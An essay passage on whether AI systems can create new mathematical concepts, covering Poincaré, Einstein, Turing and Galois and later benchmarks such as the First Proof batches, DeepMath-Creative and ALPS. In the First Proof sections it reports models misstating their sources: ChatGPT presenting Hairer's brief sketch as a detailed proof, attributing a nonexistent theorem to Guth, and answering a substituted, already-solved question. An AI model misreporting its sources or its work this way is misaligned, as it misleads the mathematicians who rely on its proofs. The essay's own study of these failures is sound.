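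The idea of reordering an equation's roots came from Lagrange, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy had studied how to combine such reorderings in 1815. Galois added the idea of treating a whole collection of reorderings as a single object with its own structure. The concept of a group was still unfinished, since Arthur Cayley did not try to define groups without reference to equations until 1854.

### Poincaré's Fuchsian functions

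The sine function repeats every 2π. Elliptic functions, which many nineteenth-century mathematicians studied, repeat in two directions of the complex plane. Fuchsian functions keep their value under a larger family of changes, which replace z with (az + b)/(cz + d) for infinitely many choices of the real numbers a, b, c and d.

*L'Invention Mathématique* describes how Henri Poincaré discovered Fuchsian functions. He had spent fifteen days trying to prove that no such functions existed. One evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had found a class of these functions that came from the hypergeometric series. He then tried to write them as quotients of two series, guided by the analogy with elliptic functions.

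Some time later, as Poincaré stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, he realized that the changes of z he had been using were the same as the rigid motions of non-Euclidean geometry. Doubling z, for example, preserves distances in that geometry. It moves i and 2i to 2i and 4i, and both pairs are log 2 apart.

The historian Jeremy Gray writes that Poincaré brought together complex functions, linear differential equations, Riemann surfaces and non-Euclidean geometry in a completely unexpected way. This is recombination on a grand scale, but some of it was less new than Poincaré thought. According to a biography on the University of St Andrews website, earlier work had already provided examples of the kind of functions he was studying. On 12 June 1881, Felix Klein wrote to Poincaré that his notes closely resembled Klein's own recent work. Poincaré conceded on 15 June that Klein had found some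 of the results first, and wrote on 22 June that he expected to recognize others in a paper by Hermann Schwarz. In Boden's terms, those results were new to Poincaré but not to history.

Poincaré holds that mathematical creation depends on selection: "Invention is discernment, choice." Making new combinations of known things is not enough, he argues, because anyone could do that and nearly all the combinations would be worthless. He adds that the most fruitful combinations often join distant fields, though most such combinations are sterile.

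Poincaré then asks how the unconscious mind finds good combinations of ideas. He prefers the explanation that it combines ideas blindly and that only beautiful combinations reach consciousness. But he sees that there are too many combinations for a blind search, so he adds that the earlier conscious work, which seemed wasted, has already picked out promising ideas. He compares these ideas to hooked atoms that the work has taken down from a wall and set moving, so that they can collide and join.

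The process this theory describes resembles a program that generates candidates and filters them, with training that narrows the candidates in advance. Poincaré nonetheless held that a machine could never carry out this process, because the rules for choosing are "felt rather than formulated". His argument is strong against a machine whose makers must write down every rule, but much weaker against a language model, because training adjusts the model's parameters until its choices improve, without developers ever stating the rules.

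Poincaré's testimony needs some caution because he published it more than 25 years after the events. Gangloff cites a psychological finding that people confidently misidentify the causes of their own behaviour. The letters and the mathematics are better evidence of what Poincaré drew on than his memory of the omnibus.

### Einstein's falling observer

In 1907, while writing a review of special relativity, Albert Einstein could not fit gravity into the theory. He had tried the obvious changes to Newton's theory of gravity, but they made a body's downward acceleration depend on its sideways speed. According to John Norton's *Einstein for Everyone*, other physicists thought this effect too small to matter. Einstein rejected the modified theories because they contradicted Galileo's law that all bodies fall with the same acceleration.

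Two kinds of mass are involved in that law. Inertial mass measures how strongly a body resists acceleration, and gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. In Newton's theory a falling body accelerates at

a = (gravitational mass ÷ inertial mass) × g,

so all bodies fall alike only if the ratio is the same for all of them. Newton had tested this with pendulums containing equal weights of gold, silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, wood, water and wheat. By Einstein's time experiments had confirmed it to about one part in a billion. But Newton's theory gave no reason for it.

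*Einstein's Pathway to the Equivalence Principle 1905-1907* (Weinstein, 2012) traces what happened next through Einstein's own accounts. Einstein imagined someone falling from the roof of a house. Anything the person lets go of falls at the same rate and stays beside them, so they are entitled to regard themselves as at rest, with no gravitational field around them. Conversely, under the equivalence principle, there is a real gravitational field inside a box that accelerates steadily through empty space.

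Einstein called his realization that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight "the happiest thought of my life". He described it as an analogy with electromagnetic induction, where a moving magnet's electric field exists for one observer and not for another. The thought therefore joined the seventeenth-century law that all bodies fall at the same rate to an idea from nineteenth-century physics. It was original because it turned a coincidence that physicists had known for more than two hundred years into a principle.

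### Turing's clerk

When Alan Turing wrote his 1936 paper, a "computer" was a person who calculated by following rules. David Hilbert had asked for a definite procedure that would decide whether any statement follows from the rules of logic. Turing suspected there was none, but to prove it, he first had to define exactly what a procedure is.

Turing considered how a clerk calculates with pencil and squared paper. The clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, sees only a few squares at a time and has only finitely many states of mind. At each step the clerk looks at a symbol, perhaps changes it, moves to a nearby square and perhaps enters a new state. A finite table can list what to do in every case, so a machine can follow the table in place of the clerk.

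A machine that adds 1 to a binary number needs only one working state. It starts at the right-hand end. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (11 in decimal), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the next to 1, giving 1100 (12).

Turing then numbered the tables, much as Kurt Gödel had numbered formulas in 1931, and adapted Georg Cantor's diagonal argument to find a problem that no table can solve. Alonzo Church had shown slightly earlier, by a different method, that the answer to Hilbert's question was no. Emil Post independently described a model nearly identical to Turing's machine, in which a worker moves along a row of boxes and marks them.

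### Creation from nothing

Boden pointed out that creativity is impossible if it means making something out of nothing. The four inventions support this, since each has clear sources. Turing and Post also had the same idea in the same year, and Poincaré and Klein did within a few years of each other, which would be a strange coincidence if the ideas had come from nowhere.

Four cases cannot prove that every idea has antecedents, so it remains possible that a small part of each invention came from nothing. But nobody could distinguish that part from one whose source the inventor had forgotten or never recorded, so this possibility doesn't help in comparing people with machines. A critic who dismisses the unit distance disproof because its parts were in the literature would have to dismiss Galois's work for the same reason.

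It is better to compare what inventors did with the ideas available to them. Lagrange used reorderings of an equation's roots but did not study collections of these reorderings as objects. Newton knew that inertial and gravitational mass were equal but did not build a theory on that equality. Their successors developed theories from what others had treated as a tool or a coincidence. The fact that AI systems recombine existing ideas does not settle whether they can do this.

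### Definitions add no theorems

Formal logic makes the idea of a new mathematical concept even stranger, because a definition only names something one could already express, however clumsily. If a proof uses the word "group", one can replace the word with its definition, then replace the words in that definition, and so on until only the basic vocabulary of set theory is left. The result is a longer proof of the same theorem, so any theorem that one can state without the new word also has a proof without it.

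Galois's concept therefore made no new theorems provable, and his theorem about equations already followed from the axioms. In this sense, even the best mathematics after the axioms is rearrangement.

But the longer proof may be too long for anyone to find or read. If each of 40 definitions uses the previous one twice, writing out the last in full takes 2⁴⁰ copies of the first, or about 1.1 trillion. Definitions in real mathematics can also become this long. The logician Adrian Mathias calculated that the definition of the number 1 by Nicolas Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of French mathematicians, takes 4,523,659,424,929 symbols to write out in full. At one symbol a second, that would take more than 140,000 years.

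In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G. (2026) defines a concept as anything that reshapes a search. He gives the example of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, and asks whether dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Someone who tries arrangements learns almost nothing from each failure, but the colours show that no arrangement can work. Every domino covers one dark square and one light one, while the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

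Asvin G. distinguishes concepts that only change which moves look promising, like a chess player's sense of danger, from concepts that add new moves, like counting colours. He argues that current AI systems cannot add moves while they work on a problem, because their concepts stay fixed until the next round of training. This is true of a language model's parameters but less clearly true of its reasoning, because the model can define a term in its chain of thought and use it for the rest of the session. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture changed the vocabulary of the problem before solving it, restating it in terms of additive groups, though these terms already existed.

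The result about definitions doesn't apply to new axioms. The equivalence principle is an assumption about the world, and it has consequences that Newton's theory lacks. For example, Norton explains that clocks run more slowly lower down in a gravitational field and that gravity bends light. Einstein extended what physicists could derive, while Galois made it possible to derive more briefly what was already derivable. An argument about how physicists find new principles may therefore not apply to how mathematicians find new definitions.

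### Number and infinity as bodily metaphors

Many people who reject the idea that concepts are created from nothing think they come from bodily experience, a view called embodied cognition. Its best-known statement for mathematics is *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), by the linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez. They argue that people understand abstract subjects through metaphors that carry over the structure of familiar experiences.

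In *Where Mathematics Comes From*, George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez trace arithmetic to experiences such as collecting objects and walking along a path. Two stones added to three make the same pile as three added to two, which is why 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 seems obvious. A pile can't have fewer than zero stones, but a walker can turn round and go back past the starting point, so the path metaphor allows for negative numbers.

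Lakoff and Núñez also explain infinity through metaphor. Every process that people complete has a final result, and the metaphor gives an endless process one too. The list 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on never ends, yet mathematicians treat 0.999… as its outcome and prove that it equals 1.

If this is right, a system without a body might use the words of mathematics without the understanding from which people developed them. But mathematicians who reviewed the book found errors in its mathematics. A more basic problem is that Lakoff and Núñez mostly analyse existing ideas, which can show that a metaphor fits a concept but not that the concept's inventor used it.

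Metaphors also give way when they conflict with the rules. Neither a pile of stones nor a path explains very naturally why (−1) × (−1) = 1. The usual reason is that mathematicians want the ordinary laws of arithmetic to keep working:

0 = (−1) × (1 + (−1)) = −1 + (−1) × (−1).

More abstract mathematics has even less contact with the body. Nobody has physical experience of the eight-dimensional space of the cap set problem, where a line has three points and wraps round the edges. The theory that mathematical concepts come from bodily experience can be defended by saying that mathematicians reach such spaces by building metaphors on other metaphors, but that makes the theory very hard to test.

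The work of blind mathematicians shows that at least one kind of bodily experience, sight, is unnecessary for geometry. Lev Pontryagin lost his sight at 14 and became a leading topologist. Bernard Morin, blind from the age of six, worked out an explicit way to turn a sphere inside out without creasing it, allowing the surface to pass through itself. He also made clay models of the stages, so his work is compatible with the idea that geometry depends on touch and movement.

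### Zahavy and the jump

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind applies a similar idea to invention. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, takes the term "jump" from a letter in which Einstein drew a line leaping from sense experience up to a system of axioms. His argument uses the three kinds of inference that Charles Peirce distinguished:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. It cannot produce the equivalence principle, because that principle was a starting assumption.
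- Induction finds a rule in many cases. It would have given Einstein no reason to change anything, because Newton's theory fitted almost all the data. Astronomers explained the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, by an undiscovered planet called Vulcan.
- Abduction invents a rule or cause that would explain something surprising. Zahavy concludes that Einstein must have used this.

Zahavy thinks Einstein arrived at the starting assumptions of general relativity by simulating a bodily sensation. Einstein imagined that a physicist in an accelerating box would feel exactly what a person feels under gravity, and inferred that acceleration and gravity are equivalent. Zahavy grants that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. But he argues that it cannot come up with those assumptions itself, because it handles the words of physics without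 access to what they describe. He proposes building on "world models" such as Google DeepMind's Genie, which generate an environment where an AI system can act and see the results.

In a letter to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, reprinted by The Marginalian (2013), Einstein wrote that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, and that its elements were visual and "some of muscular type". But he also called "combinatory play" with those elements the essential feature of productive thought. The letter can therefore be used by sceptics of AI, who can point to the muscular elements, and by defenders, who can point to the role of combination.

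Einstein's 1907 thought about a falling observer depends less on sensation than Zahavy suggests. The observer sees that released objects stay alongside, which follows directly from Galileo's law, found in any textbook. Einstein had certainly never been in free fall long enough to check how it felt. The difficult part was deciding that the law should be a principle, and a simulator would not obviously help with that. Einstein became suspicious of the earlier theories by calculating what they predicted.

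The jump did not produce general relativity by itself. The work took until 1915, and Zahavy describes the false steps, including a mistake in 1913 that made Einstein and Marcel Grossmann abandon nearly correct equations. In a separate history of the discovery, Norton writes that Einstein's later accounts left out nearly all of these complications, and that his guiding principles alone could not have led him to the final theory.

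In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (2026) report two further objections. Zheng-Xin points out that Richard Feynman later derived the same equations from quantum field theory, largely by deduction and without imagining a falling observer. Farmer argues that people can recognize two structures as the same through a diagram or other representation, without physical interaction, and that the equivalence principle may be an example.

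Balani and Panda add their own example, Max Planck's 1900 proposal that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency. Classical physics gave every vibration the same average energy, kT, and since there is no limit to how fast a vibration can be, it predicted infinite total energy. With Planck's units, a vibration for which hν is ten times kT has an average energy of only about 1/2,200 of kT, and the total is finite. Planck reached his proposal by calculation and did not need to imagine any sensation.

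Planck's energy units are a good example, but Balani and Panda are wrong that there was no relevant data to compress. In October 1900 Planck found a formula that fitted new measurements of heat radiation, and he introduced the energy units while trying to derive it. Having a formula to explain gave him more help than Einstein had. Planck's case therefore shows that abduction does not need a body, but it does not show that abduction can work without data.

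Balani and Panda's own explanation is that genuine abduction happens only when a system incurs a physical penalty for its errors, and that a language model with fixed parameters incurs none. This explanation seems inadequate, because reinforcement learning penalizes errors during training, and they do not show why the penalty has to occur while the model is working.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests a small part of Einstein's jump by giving fourteen models constraints that rule out their usual answer. Several models correctly abandoned that answer. The researchers supplied the constraints, whereas Einstein had to propose his own, which was the harder part.

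Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences. In mathematics, he writes, the simulation would have to explore "the abstract landscape of formal systems". A language model that runs code can already do something like this by building an object, changing it and seeing exactly what happens. Asvin G. describes mathematicians as experimenters whose experiments are computations, and if that is the relevant kind of experience, machines have a great deal of it.

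### Gangloff's four routes

Gangloff thinks Zahavy was right to ask where new rules come from but wrong to expect a single answer. He describes four ways mathematicians have made concepts, and divides most of them into a part that current AI systems can do and a part he thinks they cannot.

| Route | Human example | Within reach of AI | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalizing a practice | Turing's machine | scoring a proposed formalization | choosing which practice to formalize |
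| Importing an idea from science | entropy | perhaps all of it, with better world models | most of it, until then |
| Solving a problem | Galois's groups | finding a counterexample or construction | a new kind of object that reorganizes the subject |
| Connecting distant fields | links between two descriptions of knots | spotting a connection between known quantities | building the theory that links them |

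Entropy is the example he develops furthest. Physicists used it to measure disorder in a gas. In the late 1950s Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai redefined it for abstract systems that evolve over time, such as an endless series of dice rolls. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of one roll is the sum of p × log₂(1/p). A fair four-sided die has entropy 2. So does a five-sided die with one face of probability 1/2 and four of probability 1/8, because

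1/2 × 1 + 4 × (1/8 × 3) = 2.

Donald Ornstein proved in 1970 that two such systems are the same, apart from how one labels the outcomes, exactly when their entropies are equal. The two dice therefore generate equivalent systems, even though they look different. Entropy, a concept imported from the study of gases, answered a question unrelated to gases.

Gangloff's central claim is that recombination cannot reach the last column of the table, however long a system searches, because it looks for new members of kinds that somebody has already named. More computing power would make that search more thorough but would not add new kinds.

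He admits that his account of how language models work is a conjecture based on the pattern of their successes, and that he has not proved they only recombine. He also admits that he cannot say what makes an object genuinely new, since "every new definition is, at some level, built from existing primitives", and that several of his routes may be the same process with different triggers. The concession about definitions damages his argument most, because if Galois's groups are also assembled from old parts, nothing in principle stops a system that assembles old parts from finding something like them.

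Turing's case also fits Gangloff's scheme less neatly than Gangloff supposes. He argues that language models probably have enough exposure to mathematical practice but struggle to pick out a practice as worth formalizing unless someone points to it. But Hilbert's question pointed Turing towards procedures. Turing had to define what a procedure is to answer the question in the negative, so the concept of his machine also came from solving a problem.

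In August, Gangloff observed that, apart from proofs of statements already posed, nearly all the headline results of autonomous AI systems were existence results. The evidence has changed since then. The results in OpenAI's October release were mostly of other kinds, and the Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many zeros. People had already posed those statements, so his observation excludes them. But his explanation concerns how the models work, and it predicts difficulty with general proofs as well as self-chosen ones.

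He offers a usable test, though it works only in hindsight. A new concept tends to be short and lead to further results, whereas a counterexample tends to be long and specific. The von Mangoldt chain, which people developed from a model's proof of Erdős problem #1196, fits the description of a new concept fairly well, since one formula defines it and it soon helped with other problems. It is a much smaller concept than a group, but the two do not clearly differ in kind.

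### Mathematics as shared understanding

Human mathematicians also belong to a community, which machines may lack. The topologist William Thurston, a Fields medallist, expressed this view when he wrote, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." He had learned this from experience. Early in his career he proved theorems about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers, so quickly that other people left the field. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ways of thinking, and the subject grew.

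The former mathematician David Bessis opens his essay *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) with Thurston's remark and argues that mathematicians reward theorems although the concepts are often harder and more valuable. He considers one theorem in an old preprint his second-best result, yet its proof takes only a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the definitions that would make it easy to state. One of those definitions was later key to his solution of a well-known conjecture, which made his reputation. Others developed the new language in a 700-page book.

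He announced his best theorem as a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote down the proof, hoping that somebody younger would. He now thinks that claiming the result removed everyone else's incentive to work it out. AI systems could remove that incentive on a much larger scale if they settle questions faster than people can explain the answers.

Some philosophers deny that a correct proof is a contribution until it is useful to mathematicians. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have this kind of value. They discuss Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because people develop their methods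 and concepts while looking for proofs. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026) likewise describes what machines now produce as the residue of mathematical work rather than its product.

Rav's oracle gives only verdicts, whereas an AI proof contains an argument, and people have already extracted methods from several such proofs. Fournier-Facio built a new non-sofic group from the model's criterion a day after he saw the proof. These proofs added to the community's stock of ideas in the ordinary way, through people who read and used them.

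Language models also take part in the community indirectly. Balani and Panda report an argument by Luciano Floridi and colleagues that such models work with symbols that people have already given meaning through their dealings with the world and each other. On this account, a model is a store of human culture, and its mathematics depends on everyone who wrote the texts it learned from. That is a good reason to share the credit, but it doesn't make the results unoriginal, since Galois did original work after learning mathematics from other people's books.

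The communal view is therefore convincing about value but much less so about originality. Galois's idea of a group was just as original before other mathematicians could follow it. Siméon Denis Poisson reviewed Galois's memoir on equations in 1831 and reported to the French Academy of Sciences that he could not understand it. Other mathematicians began to build on the memoir only after Joseph Liouville published it in 1846.

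## Experiments built to test for invention

Headline results make poor experiments. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat faults that Terence Tao listed in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. People leave out failures, often omit the number of attempts and the cost, and don't publish the prompts, which may contain mathematical ideas.

OpenAI's October release is better documented than most. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), its 372 families of results came from about 4,000 attempted problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. But that rate doesn't measure whether the results were inventions. Testing for invention requires ensuring beforehand that the model cannot have seen the answers.

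### Ten questions with sealed answers

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, set AI systems a test of ten questions from their own unpublished research (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). Most were lemmas, intermediate steps in larger papers. Each had a human proof of about five pages or less that, as far as the team knew, had never appeared online or in a talk. The team posted the questions with encrypted answers and released the answers about a week later.

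Other benchmarks protect their answers differently. FrontierMath keeps most of its several hundred problems private, but OpenAI funded it and has access to some of the problems and solutions. RealMath takes theorems from papers posted after a model's training data ends, so it needs a steady supply of new ones. The First Proof team tried about 20 candidate questions on current models and dropped any for which a model found an answer the team didn't already know. They also switched off data sharing, although Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30.

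The precautions did not fully work. Hairer had earlier posted a short sketch of a proof for question 1 on his home page. ChatGPT found the sketch and wrongly cited it as a detailed proof.

The team gave the questions to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think using two prompts, one of which told the model not to search the web. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that only the answers to questions 9 and 10 were correct.

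Both were closely related to published work. Question 9, from Joe Kileel, extends a theorem he had published in 2024. The model found the same algebraic relations as he did but used a different argument to prove that they work. For question 10, Tamara Kolda had asked for an efficient way to solve a large system of equations. The model's method was faster than hers and relied on an insight she had not had, though it was "obvious in hindsight". She knew that language models often retrieve existing work, so she searched for a few technical terms and found the main idea, which would otherwise have seemed new, in an earlier paper that the model had not cited.

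Some of the wrong answers look like pattern matching. Lauren Williams had asked for a random process that settles into a particular distribution, and ruled out processes whose rules use the formula for that distribution. The models often applied the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that works for any distribution because it uses its formula. In other answers, they replaced her question with a similar one that she and two colleagues had already answered in print.

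Abouzaid told Howlett that the correct AI solutions he had seen "have the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". After the pre-tests, Hairer said he had not seen a plausible example of a language model "coming up with a truly new idea", according to a New York Times interview cited in heise's *Can AI deliver new mathematical insights?*

Anyone could try the questions, and OpenAI said that six of its ten answers were probably correct. But mathematicians had given its in-house models feedback, and outside experts soon found possible gaps in at least one of the six. The Harvard Mathematics Department recalls that some public solutions were nearly impossible to check, and that it could be hard to tell how much of the work AI had done.

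Sealed answers are good evidence against the first of the four claims, that the machine retrieved the answer, but much weaker evidence against the third, that somebody already knew the connection. The model may still have encountered a proof of a closely related result, and finding that out takes an expert who knows where to look.

### Thirty referees

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), published in June, was a much stricter experiment. The team asked mathematicians for problems that need a nonstandard insight and have an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Each contributor registered in advance what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard the problem was. The contributors then tried the problems on several models, through a service that retained no data. The team dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published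 result, and another because a model's search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. The models solved none of the remaining ten.

First Proof ran the four systems itself, with one attempt per problem, 24 hours in total and no human help. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and have them check the work. ProofCouncil came from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the other two harnesses came from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Princeton.

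Thirty specialists refereed the solutions as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written which. Two or three specialists read each solution and judged it essentially flawless, in need of minor or major revisions, or fit for rejection. Solutions in the first two categories passed. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, UCLA's harness and ChatGPT on five each, and Princeton's harness on one. Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system.

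The referees also assessed novelty, and were most impressed by ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5. The problem concerns an equation like the one for heat spreading along a rod, but with random noise and a sudden push wherever the value is zero. The question was whether the system can have more than one long-run equilibrium. Jonathan Mattingly, one of the problem's contributors, had registered that several classical methods, including one based on Girsanov's theorem, would not apply because the push is too irregular. He and two colleagues had needed four to five weeks and a newer technique to solve it. ProofCouncil first controlled the push with the stochastic sewing lemma, and a classical argument using Girsanov's theorem then worked. The human proof also uses the lemma, but differently. All three referees judged ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless, and one of its intermediate results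 is stronger than the corresponding result in the human proof. The computing cost $313.

This is probably the best controlled evidence of an AI system making a new connection. The techniques were all known, but before any system had tried the classical route, an expert had written that it would not work.

Problem 3 had a more mixed result. Take some non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and keep each one independently with probability *p*. For which *p* is the total of the kept numbers always at least *p* with probability at least *p*? If there are three numbers, each 1/3, and *p* is 0.4, then at least two have to survive. The probability of that is

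3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

which is less than 0.4, so *p* = 0.4 fails. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov had noticed a link to a conjecture almost 40 years old about sets of numbers with a non-negative sum, and used partial results on it to show that every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ works. ProofCouncil showed that *p* = 1/k works for every whole number k, and that *p* = 2/k works for k of 6 or more. The second family appeared to be new. Its main tool was in fact a case of the same old conjecture after a trivial rescaling, but ProofCouncil did not recognize it and so missed the published results that cover very small *p*. A system that was only matching its problem to the literature would have been expected to do the opposite.

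Problem 7 was about a concept too recent to be in any training data. Sucharit Sarkar and two colleagues had defined a kind of space built from the ways of joining the letters of a word with arcs, and Sarkar wrote that the challenge lay in "comprehending" the definition. The team had spent two or three hours trying to prove that such spaces have a certain property, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. All four systems also found counterexamples, so they can use an unpublished concept, which is much easier than inventing one.

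The referees were more critical of the solutions' style. The solutions tended to explain routine steps in great detail and rush through the hard ones, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the result. One referee described a correct proof of problem 6 as following the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". On problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

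No system solved problems 4, 8 or 10. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reports two explanations. Williams thinks the unsolved problems were not necessarily harder, but tended to be further from anything already in the literature. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said that in some cases the systems lacked one more "critical and unexpected idea". Both remarks suggest that AI systems in June were worse at finding ideas far from existing work, though three problems are too few to show it.

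### Nine out of ten

By October most of the gap had closed. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) used problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages, and the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which tests another system on the same problems, explains that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counted as correct. A wrong answer could therefore lose points, while declining to answer scored zero. Siege, an Anthropic harness for Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and got three right, and the harness MerLean got four right.

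| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Graders | the contributors | 30 referees | 30 referees |
| ProofCouncil | did not take part | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model alone | ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, at most 2 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, 5 | GPT-6 Astra, 7 |
| Solved by at least one system | 2 | 7 | 10 |

The February column shows the organisers' own trial. The batches used different problems, so the table shows only a rough trend. But the allowed length of the human proofs rose each time, so it is unlikely that the problems just became easier. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's $36, and that an entrant built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, solved none of the problems. The referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

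First Proof divides mathematical research into choosing questions, developing theories and definitions, and proving answers, and tests only the last. In the June report, the designers acknowledge that they have no "concrete proposals" for measuring whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions and frameworks. They give the example of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which became possible only after William Thurston found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton invented a new kind of dynamics to describe how they change. First Proof could have given Perelman's proof a high score, but it had no way to score Thurston's or Hamilton's contributions.

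### Benchmarks of creativity

*DeepMath-Creative* (2025), by a team at Tongji University in Shanghai, is one of the few benchmarks designed specifically to test mathematical creativity. The team distinguishes between creating new concepts, such as groups, new methods, such as the calculus of variations, and new examples, such as John Milnor's exotic spheres. The benchmark tests only the creation of new examples, which the team chose because it considers concrete examples easier to check.

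The benchmark has 179 problems, about half in algebra and the rest in analysis and topology. About 60% are at undergraduate level and the others at master's level. In each problem, the model has to prove a statement or give a counterexample, without being told which. A correct answer scores 1, a flawed attempt in the right direction 0.5, and an attempt in the wrong direction 0. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score in May 2025, about 70%. The team concluded that the models were probably recombining memorized patterns rather than showing genuine creativity.

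The benchmark can't support that conclusion. One of the team's examples, from real analysis, concerns a bounded sequence of functions gₙ for which the integral of f × gₙ approaches the integral of f × g for every suitable f. The problem is whether gₙ must then get close to g, except on a set whose size shrinks to zero. It need not, and the usual counterexample is gₙ(x) = sin(nx). As n grows, the oscillations cancel out against any f, so the integrals approach 0, but for large n the absolute value of sin(nx) is still above 1/2 on about two thirds of the interval. Many analysis courses teach this example, so a model or a student who gives it may have remembered it.

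The scoring is also generous. About 60% of the problems need a counterexample, so a model that answered every problem with an incorrect counterexample would still score about 30%. A score below 100% could reflect a lack of creativity or a lack of skill. The same models scored about 85% on the team's set of ordinary undergraduate problems, and the drop to 70% may only mean that the creative problems were harder.

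One of the findings is clearly out of date. In 2025 the team reported that no model had an effective strategy for open problems, but OpenAI's models have since solved hundreds. In April, six weeks before the unit distance disproof, two of the founders, Chen and Jiang (2026), were still asking in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* why creative thinking was so difficult for AI to match.

*ALPS* (Xie, Ye and Zhang, 2026) deals with recall much better, because a program can generate as many new problems as needed. Each problem is a single equation about an unspecified way of combining two things, written ◇. For example, x ◇ y = y ◇ x holds when ◇ is addition but not when it is subtraction. A set with only one element satisfies every such equation, so the question is whether any larger set does.

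If a finite set of two or more elements satisfies an equation, a computer can find it by trying all the possibilities. Xie and colleagues therefore keep only equations for which a program has proved that no such set exists. On a finite set, a function from the set to itself that never gives the same output twice must reach every element. On an infinite set it may not. For example, n → n + 1 never repeats a value on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … but misses 0. To prove that no finite set works, the program looks for an equation that forces some function never to repeat a value, and that would allow only one element if the function also reached every element. Each equation that passes either forces all elements to be equal or is satisfied by some infinite set. The solver must decide which and prove it, and another program checks the proof.

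Of 10,474 generated equations, 7,483 passed. The screening programs settled 3,342 of these, leaving 4,141. Eight configurations of the best automated provers settled only 2.2% of the remainder, and giving each prover twenty times more computing added 0.6%. The strongest language model that Xie and colleagues tested solved 14% of the problems where the answer is a proof that all elements are equal, but none where it had to construct an infinite set.

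That zero is the most striking failure in these experiments, and the task required a skill close to the one models seemed to show with the unit distance conjecture. But the unit distance model could use a large literature on number fields, whereas hardly anything has been written about these equations. The result suggests that models construct objects well when they can borrow from existing work, and badly when they have to start almost from scratch.

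If the model succeeded at a construction task, that would show it had not retrieved the object. It would not show that the model had invented a new concept, because the kind of object is fixed in advance, as it was for FunSearch. It might not show a new connection either, because Xie and colleagues generate equations by extending others already known to have infinite solutions, and someone who knew the original equation's solution might only have to adapt it.

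Researchers can also test for contamination without writing new problems. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) contains 398 research-level problems from theoretical computer science, divided by whether they first appeared before or after a model's assumed training cutoff. A model that depended on memory should do much better on the older ones. GPT-5.5 solved 19 of the 188 problems in one group (10.1%) and 23 of the 210 in the other (11.0%). With groups of this size, a difference of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the comparison rules out only a large effect. It also can't detect newer problems whose solutions resemble older ones.

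### Models that stop at a date

All these tests have difficulty with new concepts, whose value may take decades to become clear. Tests based on past inventions avoid this problem because people have already judged those inventions. A proposal linked to Demis Hassabis, sometimes called the Einstein test, is to train a model only on text from before general relativity and see whether it arrives at the theory. The theory would be new to the model, though people already know it. If no later text had leaked into the training data, success would answer all the sceptic's claims, including the one about new concepts, except the claim that the techniques were known. No other method described here could do so.

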